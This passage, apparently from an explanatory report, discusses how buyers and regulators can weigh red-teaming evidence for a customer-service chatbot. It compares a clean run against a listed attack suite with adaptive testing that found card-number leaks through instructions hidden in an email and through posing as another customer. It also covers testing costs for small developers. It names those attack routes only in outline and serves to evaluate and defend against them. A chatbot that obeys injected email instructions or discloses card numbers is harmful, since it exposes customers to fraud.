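| System tested | "Our latest model" | Version 4.2, with the instructions, email access and reply filter that customers will get |
| Testing | 500 listed attacks, run once each | The same 500 attacks, then 40 hours of adaptive attacks by two outside testers |
| Result | No successes | Two ways to get a card number: hidden instructions in an email, and posing as another customer |
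| Follow-up | None | Developers fixed both causes. On version 4.3, 60 reworded attacks failed, and a second 40-hour exercise found no disclosures |
| Check on testers | None | They found the auditor's planted flaw in both exercises |
| Ordinary requests | Not tested | Chatbot completed 96 percent |

Buyers could be wrong to prefer A's perfect score to B's two serious failures, as many would. A chatbot is weak here if a competent fraudster could get a card number from it within 40 hours, and strong otherwise. If developers have prepared for the suite, as in the earlier example, A's result raises the chance that its chatbot is strong from 50 to only 52 percent.

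For B, it makes sense to start lower, say at 30 percent, because a system with two known weaknesses probably has others. If the testers have a 40 percent chance of finding a remaining weakness in every ten hours, they would miss it for 40 hours about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The chance that B's repaired chatbot is strong is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.13) ≈ 77 percent

B's report supports a claim of safety much better than A's, but nearly all of that support comes from the second exercise. If that exercise had lasted only ten hours, B's figure would be 42 percent, lower than A's. If the testers share a blind spot that raises their chance of missing a weakness to 40 percent, B's figure is 52 percent, the same as A's. B could reduce that risk by using different testers for the second exercise.

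A's chatbot may still be safer. A's report doesn't show whether A trained the chatbot on the suite, whether anyone attacked it through email, or whether it refuses ordinary customers. B's report doesn't show what a fraudster could do with 200 hours or inside knowledge, covers no harm except the disclosure of card numbers, and will become less useful once B changes the model. The shop could ask A for the same 40-hour exercise before choosing.

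Buyers should be careful not to penalize B for disclosing weaknesses it found and fixed. If suppliers lose contracts for this, they will learn to hire testers who don't find weaknesses.

### The burden on small developers

Tests like B's cost about the same whether the developer has four customers or 400. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, a 40-hour exercise that includes a second, flawed copy of the chatbot takes about 80 hours and costs $16,000. If the first exercise finds a weakness and the developer has to repeat it, the total is $32,000. That is $80 per customer for a developer with 400 customers and $8,000 per customer for one with four.

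Paperwork adds to the cost. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes the AI Act as especially burdensome for small companies and individual developers, who often lack the legal expertise to interpret it. Under the Code, small signatories can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, which the office "may" provide but doesn't have to.

Letting a small developer make a narrower claim would be fairer than accepting weaker evidence for a broad one. According to TAIRC, a small institution can produce credible evidence if it tests one system, in one setting, for one or two serious risks. Its team could consist of a subject specialist, someone who knows the technology, an independent person to settle disputed results, and someone responsible for acting on the findings.

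A small developer can also rely on its model supplier's tests and spend its own testing hours on what it added, such as the connection to the shop's inbox. A regulator could set the required hours by the potential harm and the number of users, since a service with few customers usually attracts fewer attackers. Exempting small firms would be harder to justify, because a stolen card number harms the customer just as much when the developer is small. If a firm can afford only the listed attacks and ten hours of adaptive testing by email, it can report that, and the shop can decide whether to give the chatbot access to card numbers.
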